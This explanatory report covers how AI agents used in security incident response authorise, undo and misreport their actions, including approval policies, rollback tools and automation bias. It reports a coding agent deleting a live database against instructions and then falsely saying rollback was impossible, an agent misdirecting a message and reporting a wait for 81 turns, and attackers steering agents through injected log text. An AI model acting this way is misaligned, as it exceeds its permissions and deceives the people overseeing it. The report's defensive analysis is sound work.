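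Kang and colleagues compared their own reversibility check with a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation method. The simplified method improved the average task score in seven of the 18 combinations of model and company, and their own check improved it in eight. That is weak evidence that adding compensations makes an agent better at its job, though task scores don't directly measure how much harm an undo prevents.

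Cordon is meant to catch harm that no single step reveals. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call team's channel. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could send the key to everyone in the channel. Cordon tracks which sources each result came from and can block the message before it leaves. It stopped all 45 risky tasks in the paper's tests, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. Chen, Dong and colleagues built those tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the margin is likely to be smaller on other tasks.

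Cordon's rollback took about four milliseconds and left no stray changes, and the agent could resume its task in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command typically left 73 differences behind, and the agent couldn't resume in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup let the agent resume in 12 trials, but it missed changes to file permissions. Cordon did better because the changes had never reached the real files and it only had to discard them.

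Holding changes back puts irreversible steps last almost automatically. That works for a notice to customers but not for containment, because a thief stays logged in while the account's suspension waits in a queue. Billing also can't test a new password until the database accepts it. A response agent could use Cordon's queue for messages and reports but would have to make most containment changes directly.

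Planarian lets remote changes take effect at once and prepares to reverse them. The current prototype does this only for databases. When the agent changes or deletes rows, Planarian saves the old values in the same transaction, so the agent can't make a change without a record of how to undo it. Planarian also saves the local files and running programs between actions. In system and database administration tasks, this added only 1% to 3% to the completion time. The paper's most striking result is a 15-fold improvement in score in the video game *Mario*, where the agent could return to saved points and try again.

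Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the part of the remote service that the agent uses. That assumption is reasonable for a private test database but not for one that records customers' orders, where restoring an old row could erase a newer purchase. Planarian would presumably also refuse to revoke the leaked password, since that has no safe compensation. Refusing would preserve the guarantee that everything can be undone, but the repair would stop before its most important step.

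### Restoring an agent without repeating its actions

Developers often save an agent's progress in checkpoints so that the agent can continue after a crash. A checkpoint may include the agent's conversation, its plan and the results so far, but usually not the state of anything outside the agent. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines 12 checkpoint systems, including LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. When an agent resumes from a LangGraph checkpoint, it repeats the steps that came after the checkpoint, including any calls to outside tools.

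Suppose a response agent saves a checkpoint at 3:00 a.m., emails a warning to 2,000 customers at 3:02 and crashes at 3:03. When the agent resumes from the checkpoint, it has no record of the email and sends it again. It could repeat a payment in the same way. Rerunning step 1 of the password repair could change the new password again and cut off every service that had just received it.

*L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, has a separate label for actions whose outside effects may remain after the agent's own state is restored.

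An agent can also repeat an action when nothing has been restored. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from faults, describes a payment that goes through but whose reply is lost. The agent sees only a timeout, which looks the same whether or not the money has moved, so it may send the payment again.

Conventional software handles this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a language model writes its request afresh each time. The wording may change, so a key calculated from the new text may not match the first key. A safer key would identify the step, for example "incident 41, customer warning". Software outside the model should store the key before sending the request, in a place that restoring a checkpoint doesn't overwrite.

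This works only if the receiving service checks the keys. If it doesn't, the agent should look for the email or payment in the service's records before trying again, and ask a human if the records are unclear. After a crash, Cordon resends an action it may already have sent only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that should have ended. If an analyst approved one restart of the payment server, an agent restored to the moment before that restart might use the approval again. Ding and colleagues describe a defence that records irreversible effects and uses the record to decide whether the agent should replay the earlier run or start a new branch. The same defence should cover the record of used approvals.

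Planarian avoids part of the problem by not rolling back the agent's memory. It restores the files and the database, then gives the agent a note on which state it has returned to and what happened on earlier attempts. The agent still remembers sending the email, even though its files are back to how they were at 3:00.

That memory is also useful when the agent's plan was at fault. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An AI model classified the failures, and most of the runs were attempts to answer questions rather than repair systems, so the proportions may differ in incident response. But an agent that revokes the wrong password because its plan lists the wrong account will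 do so again if it is restored to any checkpoint that includes the plan, unless it learns what went wrong.

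## Deciding who or what authorises each action

After an organisation has rated its response actions by reach, importance and reversibility, it has to turn the ratings into rules that software can enforce. Each rule covers one class of action on one kind of target, such as isolating employees' laptops. The rule sets the authorisation tier, the evidence the agent needs, the assets the agent must not touch and the number of actions the agent may take. It also names a person who is accountable for the rule.

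### The parts of a rule

Software should be able to check whether the evidence requirement is met. An agent may report that it is 80% sure of an attack, but that figure comes from the model and may not match how often the model is right. A requirement for two signals from different tools is easier to enforce, and the organisation can look up how often past alerts with those signals turned out to be real. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe a similar rule in SENTINEL-RL, the research system that keeps login records in a graph database. Its software blocks a verdict until the agent has evidence from at least two distinct sources. The sources must also be independent, because two alerts that rely on the same login record are only one piece of evidence.

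Protected assets are the machines and accounts that the agent can't act on without approval. They should include systems whose failure would stop the business, as well as whatever people need to undo the agent's mistakes, such as the on-call engineer's laptop and the server that controls isolation. Because the agent can't contain an attacker on a protected machine without approval, the rule should make it call someone at once when it detects one there.

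The rule should cap how many laptops are isolated at one time as well as how many an agent may isolate per hour. With only an hourly limit of 20, an agent could have 160 laptops offline by the end of an eight-hour night. In the earlier example, a needless isolation cost $200 as long as the help desk could keep up, so a cap of 20 would limit the damage from a faulty detection rule to about $4,000. The cap has to apply to the combined total from every agent and script in the company, or three agents could isolate 60 laptops between them.

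Accountability is easy to lose when nobody approves the individual action. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports that half of organisations hold the human decision-maker accountable when an AI mistake causes a security failure, while nearly 18% have no clear owner. An analyst who approves a shutdown is the decision-maker, but when an agent acts first and reports afterwards, there isn't one unless the organisation names someone when it adopts the rule allowing the action. That person also needs the power to change or suspend the rule, or they will be blamed for something they can't fix.

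### A sample policy

The policy below is for the company in the earlier examples. The limits are illustrative, and another company would need its own.

| Action | Tier | Evidence required | Limits and protected assets | Who answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Act and report | Two signals from different tools | 20 at one time; not the on-call staff's laptops | Head of endpoint security | A mistake costs about $200 and the help desk can reverse it |
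| Suspend an employee's account | Act and report | An unfamiliar login and a suspicious change to the account | 10 at one time; not emergency administrator accounts | Head of identity systems | A thief can do a lot in ten minutes, and the owner can be back at work soon after a mistake |
| Block the payment server's connections to unfamiliar addresses | Act after five minutes | One strong signal from the server itself | One server at a time; not the banks' addresses | Head of payments | A mistake costs about $5,000, and the payments team may recognise the connection |
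| Shut down the payment server | Act after approval | Signs that the attack continues despite the block | One server at a time; never the last one running | Head of payments | A mistake costs about $100,000 |
| Wipe and rebuild a machine | Advise | A finished investigation and a full copy of the disk | One machine at a time; not servers that hold the only copy of any data | Head of IT operations | Nobody can undo it, and isolation has already made waiting cheap |

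The laptop rule requires more evidence than the break-even probability of 4% would justify, because employees will stop tolerating an agent that is usually wrong. The account rule also acts later than it could, to avoid suspending everyone who logs in while on holiday. It would have suspended Maria's account at 2:20 a.m., when the forwarding rule appeared, rather than at 2:10, when the login did.

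A five-minute delay is useful only if someone is there to object. At night, when the payments team is asleep, it just gives the attacker five more minutes. The company might therefore keep the delay during office hours and let the agent block connections immediately at other times.

The rule for the shutdown has to specify what happens if the approver doesn't answer, because otherwise a missed call would prevent the shutdown just as a deliberate refusal would. The agent could leave the block in place while it waits and call a second person after five minutes.

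In the last row, the agent can recommend a wipe but has no permission to carry one out, so an attacker who misleads the agent can't make it wipe anything.

### How Agentra checks a plan

Agentra, the research design for a response agent mentioned earlier, puts several checks between an alert and an action. Patel and colleagues give the procedure as an algorithm:

1. The software condenses the alert's evidence into a short record of what happened, when, how serious it is and what probably caused it.
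2. An AI agent called the moderator retrieves company records and outside threat reports, and rewrites or rejects suspect material.
3. Another agent, the planner, drafts a plan made up of separate actions. It has no means of carrying them out.
4. One or more AI validators vote on the plan and give reasons. If too few approve, the planner revises it, and after a set number of rounds the case goes to the security team.
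5. A human analyst approves or rejects the plan.
6. The software checks whether the affected systems have changed since the planner looked at them. If they have, it discards the plan and the analysis starts again.
7. For each action in turn, the software checks that the action is on a list of permitted ones and fits with the earlier steps. An action that relies on a machine the plan has already isolated would fail.
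8. The software calculates a risk score from the asset's importance, the action's blast radius and its reversibility. The score decides whether the action is only advice, needs an analyst's approval or needs a senior person's approval. If the action has the authority it needs, the software carries it out and logs it.

Agentra has no tier in which the agent acts alone, because even the lowest-risk plan needs an analyst. Its checks would still be useful to a company that added such a tier, since most of them don't depend on a human.

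The order of Agentra's last checks is a weakness. The software tests each action just before carrying it out, so if the third action isn't on the permitted list, the first two have already happened. The algorithm then stops and has no step for undoing them. Checking every action before starting the first would prevent most half-finished plans. Agentra also checks the affected systems for changes only once, before the first action. If a later action waits an hour for a senior manager's approval, someone should check the systems again before it runs.

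Combining three ratings into one score can also give an irreversible action a low score because its importance rating is low, so the software needs an extra rule that no irreversible action gets a low score.

### What the Agentra test measured

Patel and colleagues tested Agentra on 120 events from public security datasets, of which 58 were malicious and 62 harmless. They falsely labelled 30 of the harmless events as attacks. These stress cases show whether the system detects that an alert is wrong or just responds to the label.

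In the main result, the best version of Agentra, which used the fairly small model Qwen3-32B as planner, achieved an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.61 for fixed playbooks. F1 combines precision with recall, which here is the share of real attacks that got a response. A response counted as correct if the plan included at least one countermeasure from a reference list for that event, even if the plan would not have stopped the attack.

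With a stronger planner, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system responded to every real attack and to nearly every false one:

| Version | Real attacks answered, of 58 | False alarms answered, of 30 | Projected harmful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed playbooks | 32 | 15 | 0.0% |
| Planner alone | 52 | 29 | 16.0% |
| Planner and validator | 52 | 25 | 17.5% |
| With moderator and threat reports added | 56 | 28 | 0.9% |
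| Full system, with company records | 58 | 27 | 0.0% |

A system can respond to 90% of false alarms and still be counted as doing no harm because of how Patel and colleagues define harm. They call a plan harmful only if it recommends an irreversible action when the event is at an early stage, in which an attacker is only looking around. Isolating a healthy payment server for two hours would not count, because someone can reconnect it. An irreversible action against a harmless event would not count either if the event had been labelled as a later stage.

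The fall in the harmful share from 16% to zero is still useful, but it only brought Agentra back to the level of the fixed playbooks, which never recommended a harmful action. The harmful share rose slightly when the validator, a second AI model that reviews the plans, was added. Nearly all of the improvement came with the moderator and the threat reports. A company that counts an AI reviewer as a safeguard should test that reviewer separately.

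The researchers didn't carry out any of the plans on live systems. They estimated harm from a fixed map of which services depend on which, ran each version with a single random seed, and simulated the analyst's approval. The simulated approval is the most important limitation because, with the stronger planner, only the analyst prevents needless responses to 27 false alarms.

Other agents are better at rejecting false alarms, though they were tested on easier ones. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. If 5.8% of alerts were genuine, as in the earlier example, about 18% of the alerts such an agent treated as real would be genuine. That would be accurate enough to justify isolating a laptop but not shutting down the payment server.

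### SENTINEL-RL and the meaning of "reversible"

SENTINEL-RL gives its agent more freedom, at least in one part of the paper. The agent may gather data freely, and it may carry out reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second AI agent has checked the evidence. A human must click an approval button before the agent takes an irreversible action.

The paper is stricter elsewhere. Its architecture description requires a human click before any infrastructure change, and its table of controls requires human approval for any configuration change. The passages are consistent only if quarantining a mailbox is neither kind of change, and Vallabhaneni and colleagues don't make that distinction. A company that adopted the design would have to choose one of the two policies and then check which permissions the software actually has.

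The paper's examples are also debatable. It treats ending a live session as reversible and disconnecting a machine as irreversible. But the tool that isolated a laptop can usually reconnect it unchanged, while logging in again doesn't restore unsaved work. Disconnecting a machine may well deserve a human's approval if the machine is important, but that reason is separate from reversibility and wouldn't apply to every machine.

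SENTINEL-RL's most useful idea is to simulate containment before acting. The software applies the proposed change to a model of the network and looks for knock-on failures. For example, it should catch a plan to quarantine the company's only DNS server, the machine that turns names into network addresses. The simulation can catch only failures that involve dependencies in the model, and the model could be missing a payroll job that runs once a month. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe this simulation but report no test of it.

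The paper's tests don't cover the choice of containment either. The part of the system that learns to make decisions can choose only from four kinds of lookup and a final verdict. The paper gives a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that supposedly includes human approval, but the timing ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so it leaves out the analyst's response time, which could add minutes.

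### What governments advise

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026), an alert about attackers who use AI agents, recommends that organisations choose authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. It also recommends rehearsing responses to specific kinds of attack, such as stolen identities and leaked credentials.

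The advice fits the sample policy well, except that the alert never mentions response agents. "Authorised user" most naturally means a person. A company could argue that an agent with its own account qualifies, since the action has been approved and tested whether a person or an agent carries it out, but the alert neither supports nor rules out that reading.

The fullest official guidance on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say an agent should not take high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, without prior human approval. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions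 need approval. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

Much of this supports the approach taken here, including the advice to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. But the agencies wrote for organisations that use agents in general, and they don't discuss using them to contain attacks. They don't say whether suspending one employee's account is a low-risk task or a high-impact action, and either could reasonably be argued.

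The guidance also leaves out the harm that waiting can do. It recommends that agents stop and refer the case to a human whenever a situation is uncertain, and calls this failing safe. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that pays invoices, but when an agent has found a probable thief in Maria's mailbox, stopping leaves the thief there. Putting reversibility before efficiency doesn't resolve this, because quick containment limits risk rather than saving money. An organisation can follow the guidance and still let an agent isolate laptops, but it has to argue that isolation is low-risk, using its own figures for mistakes and undo times.

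The agencies suggest having several AI agents approve actions of moderate importance, and adding a human when the stakes are high. The Agentra results are a reason for caution here, because one validator did not reduce harmful plans.

### When approval becomes a habit

All of these policies rely on human approval for the most dangerous actions. Approval works only if people review requests carefully, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

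An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check and sells it as part of the product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and a security analyst, unlike them, expects attacks as part of the job. Even so, 5% is so low that an analyst could do several times better and still approve most bad actions.

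The check may have succeeded where Agentra's validator failed because detecting commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems is a narrower task than judging a whole plan.

Outside the experiment, users of the coding agent approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something different, so the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. The gap is still a reason to ask an analyst about a whole response, as Agentra does, instead of interrupting them for each command.

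If reviewers have limited attention, sending them more approval requests can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a reviewer five times with one that asks 300 times. By the last request, the second reviewer is clicking "approve" automatically and lets a malicious action through. This example is an illustration backed by modelling, not a study of human subjects, but it agrees with Anthropic's figures. It also makes the session guard from the earlier replay look worse, because that guard would have made 1,904 requests in harmless runs.

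*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued for sending people only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

### What analysts do with an agent's verdict

Even a rested analyst may trust the agent's account too much and discount evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* notes that few studies of trust have looked at security operations. The most useful exception is a randomised trial by Bono (2025), reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, in which 167 professional analysts sorted reported emails into malicious and harmless.

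One group saw the emails with the verdict of Microsoft's agent and a short reason for it, while a control group saw only the emails. Bono, who works at Microsoft, planted two mistakes in each queue of 25 emails: an attack that the agent called harmless and a harmless email that it called malicious, each with a plausible explanation.

| Planted mistake | Analysts who saw the verdict and got it wrong | Control group who got it wrong |
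|---|---|---|
| Attack labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |

A false "harmless" verdict from the agent nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. The analysts had some reason to trust the agent. They had been told, correctly, that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were right, and it helped them clear more of the emails that really were harmless. But a human who reads the agent's explanation is a weak check against attacks the agent misses.

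Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts, because the difference between 54% and 48% isn't statistically significant. But with just over 50 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a fairly large effect. The 48% is more worrying because it shows that analysts without AI misjudged these harmless emails about half the time, so human approval would have stopped only about half of the needless responses.

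That is much worse than in the earlier payment server example, where the reviewer approved one needless shutdown in twenty. If that reviewer approved one in two, the break-even probability would fall from about 49% to 33%. An email is a poor stand-in for a server, and an analyst would presumably take more care over a $100,000 decision. Still, a company should measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes before it relies on them.

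Results from other settings are mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and four of those studies found none. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake after right advice in 29. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

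The form of the advice also matters. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) found that those who got a recommendation accepted weaker evidence than those who worked from hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

Heavy reliance on AI seems normal in daily use. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes more than a year spent in a security operations centre, where analysts reused the AI's output in over 90% of closing reports. This would be fine if the output was correct, but the figure doesn't measure that.

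Human reviewers can also reject real attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) assumes that analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they see. In its model, having them review every alert instead of about one in eight cuts the false alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also cuts detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. If the 90% figure is roughly right, reviewing every alert is worth the lower detection rate before shutting down a payment server, but not before isolating a laptop.

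### Approving classes of action in advance

Preapproval lets people decide before an incident when the agent may act. The company decides on a weekday afternoon when the agent may suspend any employee's account, so an analyst doesn't have to decide at 2:20 a.m. whether to suspend Maria's. The people who set the rule can look at a few hundred past cases, ask the identity team what suspensions break, and test the undo. Their one careful decision replaces many that tired analysts would otherwise make, and the agent can act as soon as the evidence meets the rule.

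Preapproval also leaves analysts with fewer requests to review, so each one should get more attention. If the agent handles laptops and ordinary accounts by itself, a request about the payment server is unusual enough that an analyst is likely to review it carefully.

One objection to relying on rules is that nobody can foresee every case. The laptop rule may be sound in general but still cut off the finance director during a call with the bank. Exceptions can cover the predictable cases, and a fast undo limits the harm in the others. A more serious objection is that a mistake in a rule affects every case where the rule applies, not just one case as a bad approval does. The cap on simultaneous actions is therefore as important as the evidence requirement.

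People may also approve classes of action that are too broad. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Many had probably grown tired of the prompts. A company can guard against this by limiting each rule to a specific action and target, and by having it expire after a few months unless the person responsible for it renews it.

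Where approval is still required, reviewers need some safeguards against approving out of habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching how reviewers' acceptance rates change as they tire, moving people between tasks, and deliberately adding steps that make them engage with what they approve. For the payment server, the approver could look at the raw evidence and record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. This might take two minutes, an acceptable delay if the block on unfamiliar addresses is already in place.

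Closed alerts need a different check. Analysts in Bono's trial tended to agree when the agent called an email harmless, so asking them to confirm every closure would use up their time and catch few of the threats it missed. A better check would be to give an analyst a random sample of closed alerts each week with the agent's verdict removed.

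## How autonomous response and rollback go wrong

An agent can follow a carefully written rule and still make an incident worse, and rollback can fail when people need it. One of the most disruptive mistakes ever made by a security company shows that withdrawing a bad decision can be much easier than repairing its effects, although no AI agent was involved.

### One mistake on millions of machines

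On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines an update defining the suspicious behaviour its endpoint security software should look for. According to CrowdStrike's later analysis, the software crashed Windows by trying to read a 21st value when it had only 20. People had written the update, and a bug in an automatic checker let it through. Microsoft estimated that the crashes affected 8.5 million machines, and Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* mentions airlines, banks and retailers among the businesses disrupted.

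CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected machines that hadn't received it yet, but many of the others kept crashing at startup, before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of those machines in recovery mode and delete the faulty file, often after finding the disk's encryption key. Some organisations needed days to do this.

The correction to the July 2024 update had to arrive through the same machines that the update had crashed. A response agent could run into this problem if it isolated laptops by changing their network settings and could lift the isolation only by sending them a message. A company should therefore test an undo on a machine in the worst state that the action could leave it in. A test on a healthy machine would have been very misleading about how long that repair would take.

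Acting in stages limits the damage from a mistake. In the earlier example, a faulty rule isolated 5,000 laptops at a cost of about $25 million. If the agent had isolated 50 and waited ten minutes for signs of trouble, the cost might have been about $10,000. CrowdStrike moved to staged releases after the outage. But ten minutes is a long time in a fast attack, and some faults appear much later, such as a payroll job that fails at the end of the month. Staging makes the most sense when one new detection rule triggers all the actions, and less when each laptop has its own independent evidence of an attack.

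Operators can often spot this failure from a sudden jump in actions attributed to the same rule. They should also watch for machines that stop reporting, since a crashed laptop can't send an error message.

A mistake can also grow within one incident. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about repeated repairs by AI agents, describes how an agent can base further actions on a wrong first decision. Suppose an agent wrongly suspends the service account that runs payroll. The payroll program keeps trying to log in, and the agent mistakes the failed logins for a password-guessing attack and isolates the payroll server. Every new alert seems to confirm the original diagnosis, although the agent caused all of them.

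When several alerts start just after the agent acts, on systems that depend on the one it changed, the agent may have caused them. The software can mark these alerts as possible side effects and require a human to review them before the agent takes another step. It shouldn't discard them, because an attacker may also react within seconds of the agent's action.

### Losing the way back

If an agent isolates the server that handles a company's logins, engineers may be unable to log in to the tool that would reconnect it. They would then have to go to the data centre to undo an action that can normally be reversed remotely.

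At PocketOS, an AI agent erased both the database and its backups, but the two were already stored on the same volume. Facebook's October 2021 outage better illustrates how an automatic safety measure can cut off the people who need to repair the damage.

During routine maintenance, a command accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. The company's DNS servers, which let other computers find its services, were set to withdraw their own addresses from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one site is faulty, because traffic then goes to the healthy ones, but every site lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew their addresses. Facebook's engineers later explained that the loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they normally used to investigate outages. They had to send people to the data centres, and the outage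 lasted about six hours.

Losing communications can also make an incident harder to diagnose. According to a commentary in the trade publication Security Magazine, Cloudflare's status page went down during its November 2025 outage, and the response team at first misidentified the cause, partly because communication had broken down. An agent that cuts off the company's chat system could likewise make it harder for its supervisors to find the cause of an incident.

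The sample policy's list of protected assets prevents the obvious cases, but it is less useful when several actions are harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose only four engineers can release isolated machines, and the agent isolates their laptops one at a time over a night, each on good evidence. After the fourth, nobody can release any isolated machine. The software should therefore count the working recovery routes before each action, and call a human if the action would leave fewer than two.

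A route counts only if it works without the systems that the agent may isolate. It might be an emergency account with its own login method, a separate connection to the isolation tool, or a phone list on paper. The company has to test these routes regularly, because an emergency password that nobody has tried for two years may well fail. It also has to monitor them closely, because an account that the agent can't suspend would be very useful to an attacker.

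Operators may have only a minute or two of warning before they lose access. A small program on a separate network can log in to the recovery tools every minute and raise an alarm when a login fails. If that happens right after one of the agent's actions, that action is the first thing to reverse.

### When the agent's account is wrong

A language model's report on its work is generated text, so it can differ from what the tools did. The agent may report a repair that never happened, or wrongly tell people they can't undo a repair.

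In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then reported that rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried it and it worked. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

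If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good or spent weeks collecting it again. During an incident, a team could wipe a server it could have restored because an agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A false report that a system has been restored is probably more dangerous, because it gives people a reason to stop investigating.

Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed agent runs suggests that agents often have the evidence to correct such mistakes. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the agent's error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but none of the responses removed the faulty information. Because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed. It shows that giving an agent more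 evidence won't necessarily lead it to correct an error.

One run shows how a small error can persist. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to someone else and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An agent that asked the wrong person for approval to restart the payment server might wait just as long.

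Sometimes no agent wrote the final report. In one set of 58 runs, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software had issued a final answer anyway. The runs came from general question-answering tasks, but response agents routinely read malicious code and phishing emails, so it seems plausible that filters would interrupt them too. If that happens, the software should report that the investigation stopped early and pass the case to a human.

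The best sign of a false report is a mismatch between the agent's summary and the logs of the systems it says it changed. If the agent reports that it revoked three passwords but the login service recorded only two changes, software can catch this without another language model. As with Maria's tokens, though, a successful command doesn't prove that the old access has stopped working.

The backup system, not the agent, should provide the list of available backups, and the person on call should have a written procedure for trying a restore. It is safest to try the restore on a separate copy first, because restoring straight over the live system could destroy newer data or evidence if the agent turned out to be right.

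### Responses that an attacker provokes

Attackers can do damage by triggering automatic defences. The Conficker worm, which spread through company networks in 2008 and 2009, guessed passwords on one account after another. Many companies had set Windows to lock an account after several wrong guesses, so the worm locked out large numbers of employees even where it never found their passwords. Microsoft listed the lockouts among the signs of infection. The lockouts were probably a side effect, but anyone who knows the rule can cause them on purpose.

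A response agent can take more actions than a lockout rule, and it reads text that outsiders can write. Log entries may include the name a visitor typed into a form, and a phishing report includes the phishing email. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini et al., 2025) showed that an attacker without access to the AI agents could lead them to carry out harmful repairs by getting a cloud service to record misleading text.

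The main defence is the requirement for independent signals, provided that the attacker can't write to both sources. A login record and a report from the laptop's endpoint software meet that test, because an attacker would have to control both systems to forge both. For an action against an important server, the rule could require at least one signal that doesn't depend on anything an outsider wrote.

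Pasquini and colleagues also proposed removing user-supplied text from the records before the agent reads them. That works for many faults in cloud services, where error codes and timings are usually enough for a diagnosis. It works less well for phishing, since the agent has to read the email to judge it. A safer approach for phishing is to have one model read the email and fill in a short form with fixed choices. Another component then uses the form to decide what to do, without ever seeing the email. An attacker may still cause a wrong answer on the form but can't add a new instruction.

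Rate limits restrict the damage an attacker can do by provoking the agent into responding, but an attacker could also try to exhaust the limit. If the agent may isolate only 20 laptops, false alerts on 20 harmless ones would leave it unable to isolate one that is actually compromised. The company can reserve part of the limit for important machines and call in an analyst once the agent has used half. Raising the limit automatically would let an attacker provoke the agent into isolating more machines.

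An attacker may also benefit from a response that is correct but too early. Security Magazine, summarising a joint government advisory on common mistakes, reports that blocking an attacker's servers in advance can stop defenders from seeing what the attacker is doing. The advisory also warns that an early password reset may fix nothing, because the attacker probably has several sets of credentials. This is a drawback of the act-and-report tier. Acting still seems better for Maria's account, since the thief is reading her mail, but if the agent can search for other stolen accounts in seconds, it should do so before suspending hers.

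Provoked responses are hard to recognise from one case. Operators should be suspicious if the agent's actions mostly affect the business's most critical systems, if the evidence consists mainly of text from outside, or if the agent suddenly responds unusually to a familiar kind of alert.

### Restoring the attacker's access

A rollback can succeed technically and still let the attacker back in, usually because the saved copy was made after the intrusion began. Microsoft's directory backups, for example, go back five days at most. If an attacker created a hidden administrator account eight days ago, every available copy includes it.

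Restoring an older backup loses more work. Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on the 20th and finds that the attacker first logged in on the 12th. Restoring the backup from the 11th would remove whatever the attacker planted, but also more than a week of customers' orders. The company could instead rebuild the server's programs from a clean source and copy over only the recent orders. That would keep most of the work, but somebody would have to check the data too, because databases can also store accounts and scheduled jobs, which the attacker may have added.

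*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends preparing clean recovery baselines before an incident. A baseline is a known good version of a system, which is more useful than a recent backup when nobody knows the date of the break-in. But a server rebuilt from a six-month-old baseline lacks six months of security patches, so the agent should keep it off the network until it has installed them.

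A rollback can also remove a fix without anyone noticing. In September 2024, Microsoft disclosed that updates to an old edition of Windows 10 had undone earlier security fixes in some optional components. Machines with these updates looked fully patched but were vulnerable again, and attackers had previously exploited some of the reopened holes. After any rollback, the agent should therefore check the versions of the running programs and scan for the hole, rather than rely only on a list of installed updates.

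The clearest sign that an attacker has returned is a repeat of earlier activity, such as a forwarding rule that reappears or a connection to the same outside address. The repeat may take weeks to appear, so the agent can keep a list of everything it found the first time and search for each item after the restore. The search can't find a backdoor that the first investigation missed, which is why replacing passwords and keys is safer than restoring old ones.

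### Patching in a hurry

Skipping tests on a patch saves time but can cause an outage, and the company then has to choose between a broken service and an unpatched vulnerability. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of failures in November 2026 that appeared to come from updates, security patches or other malfunctions. One hit the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence attributed it to urgent patching. The administration said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

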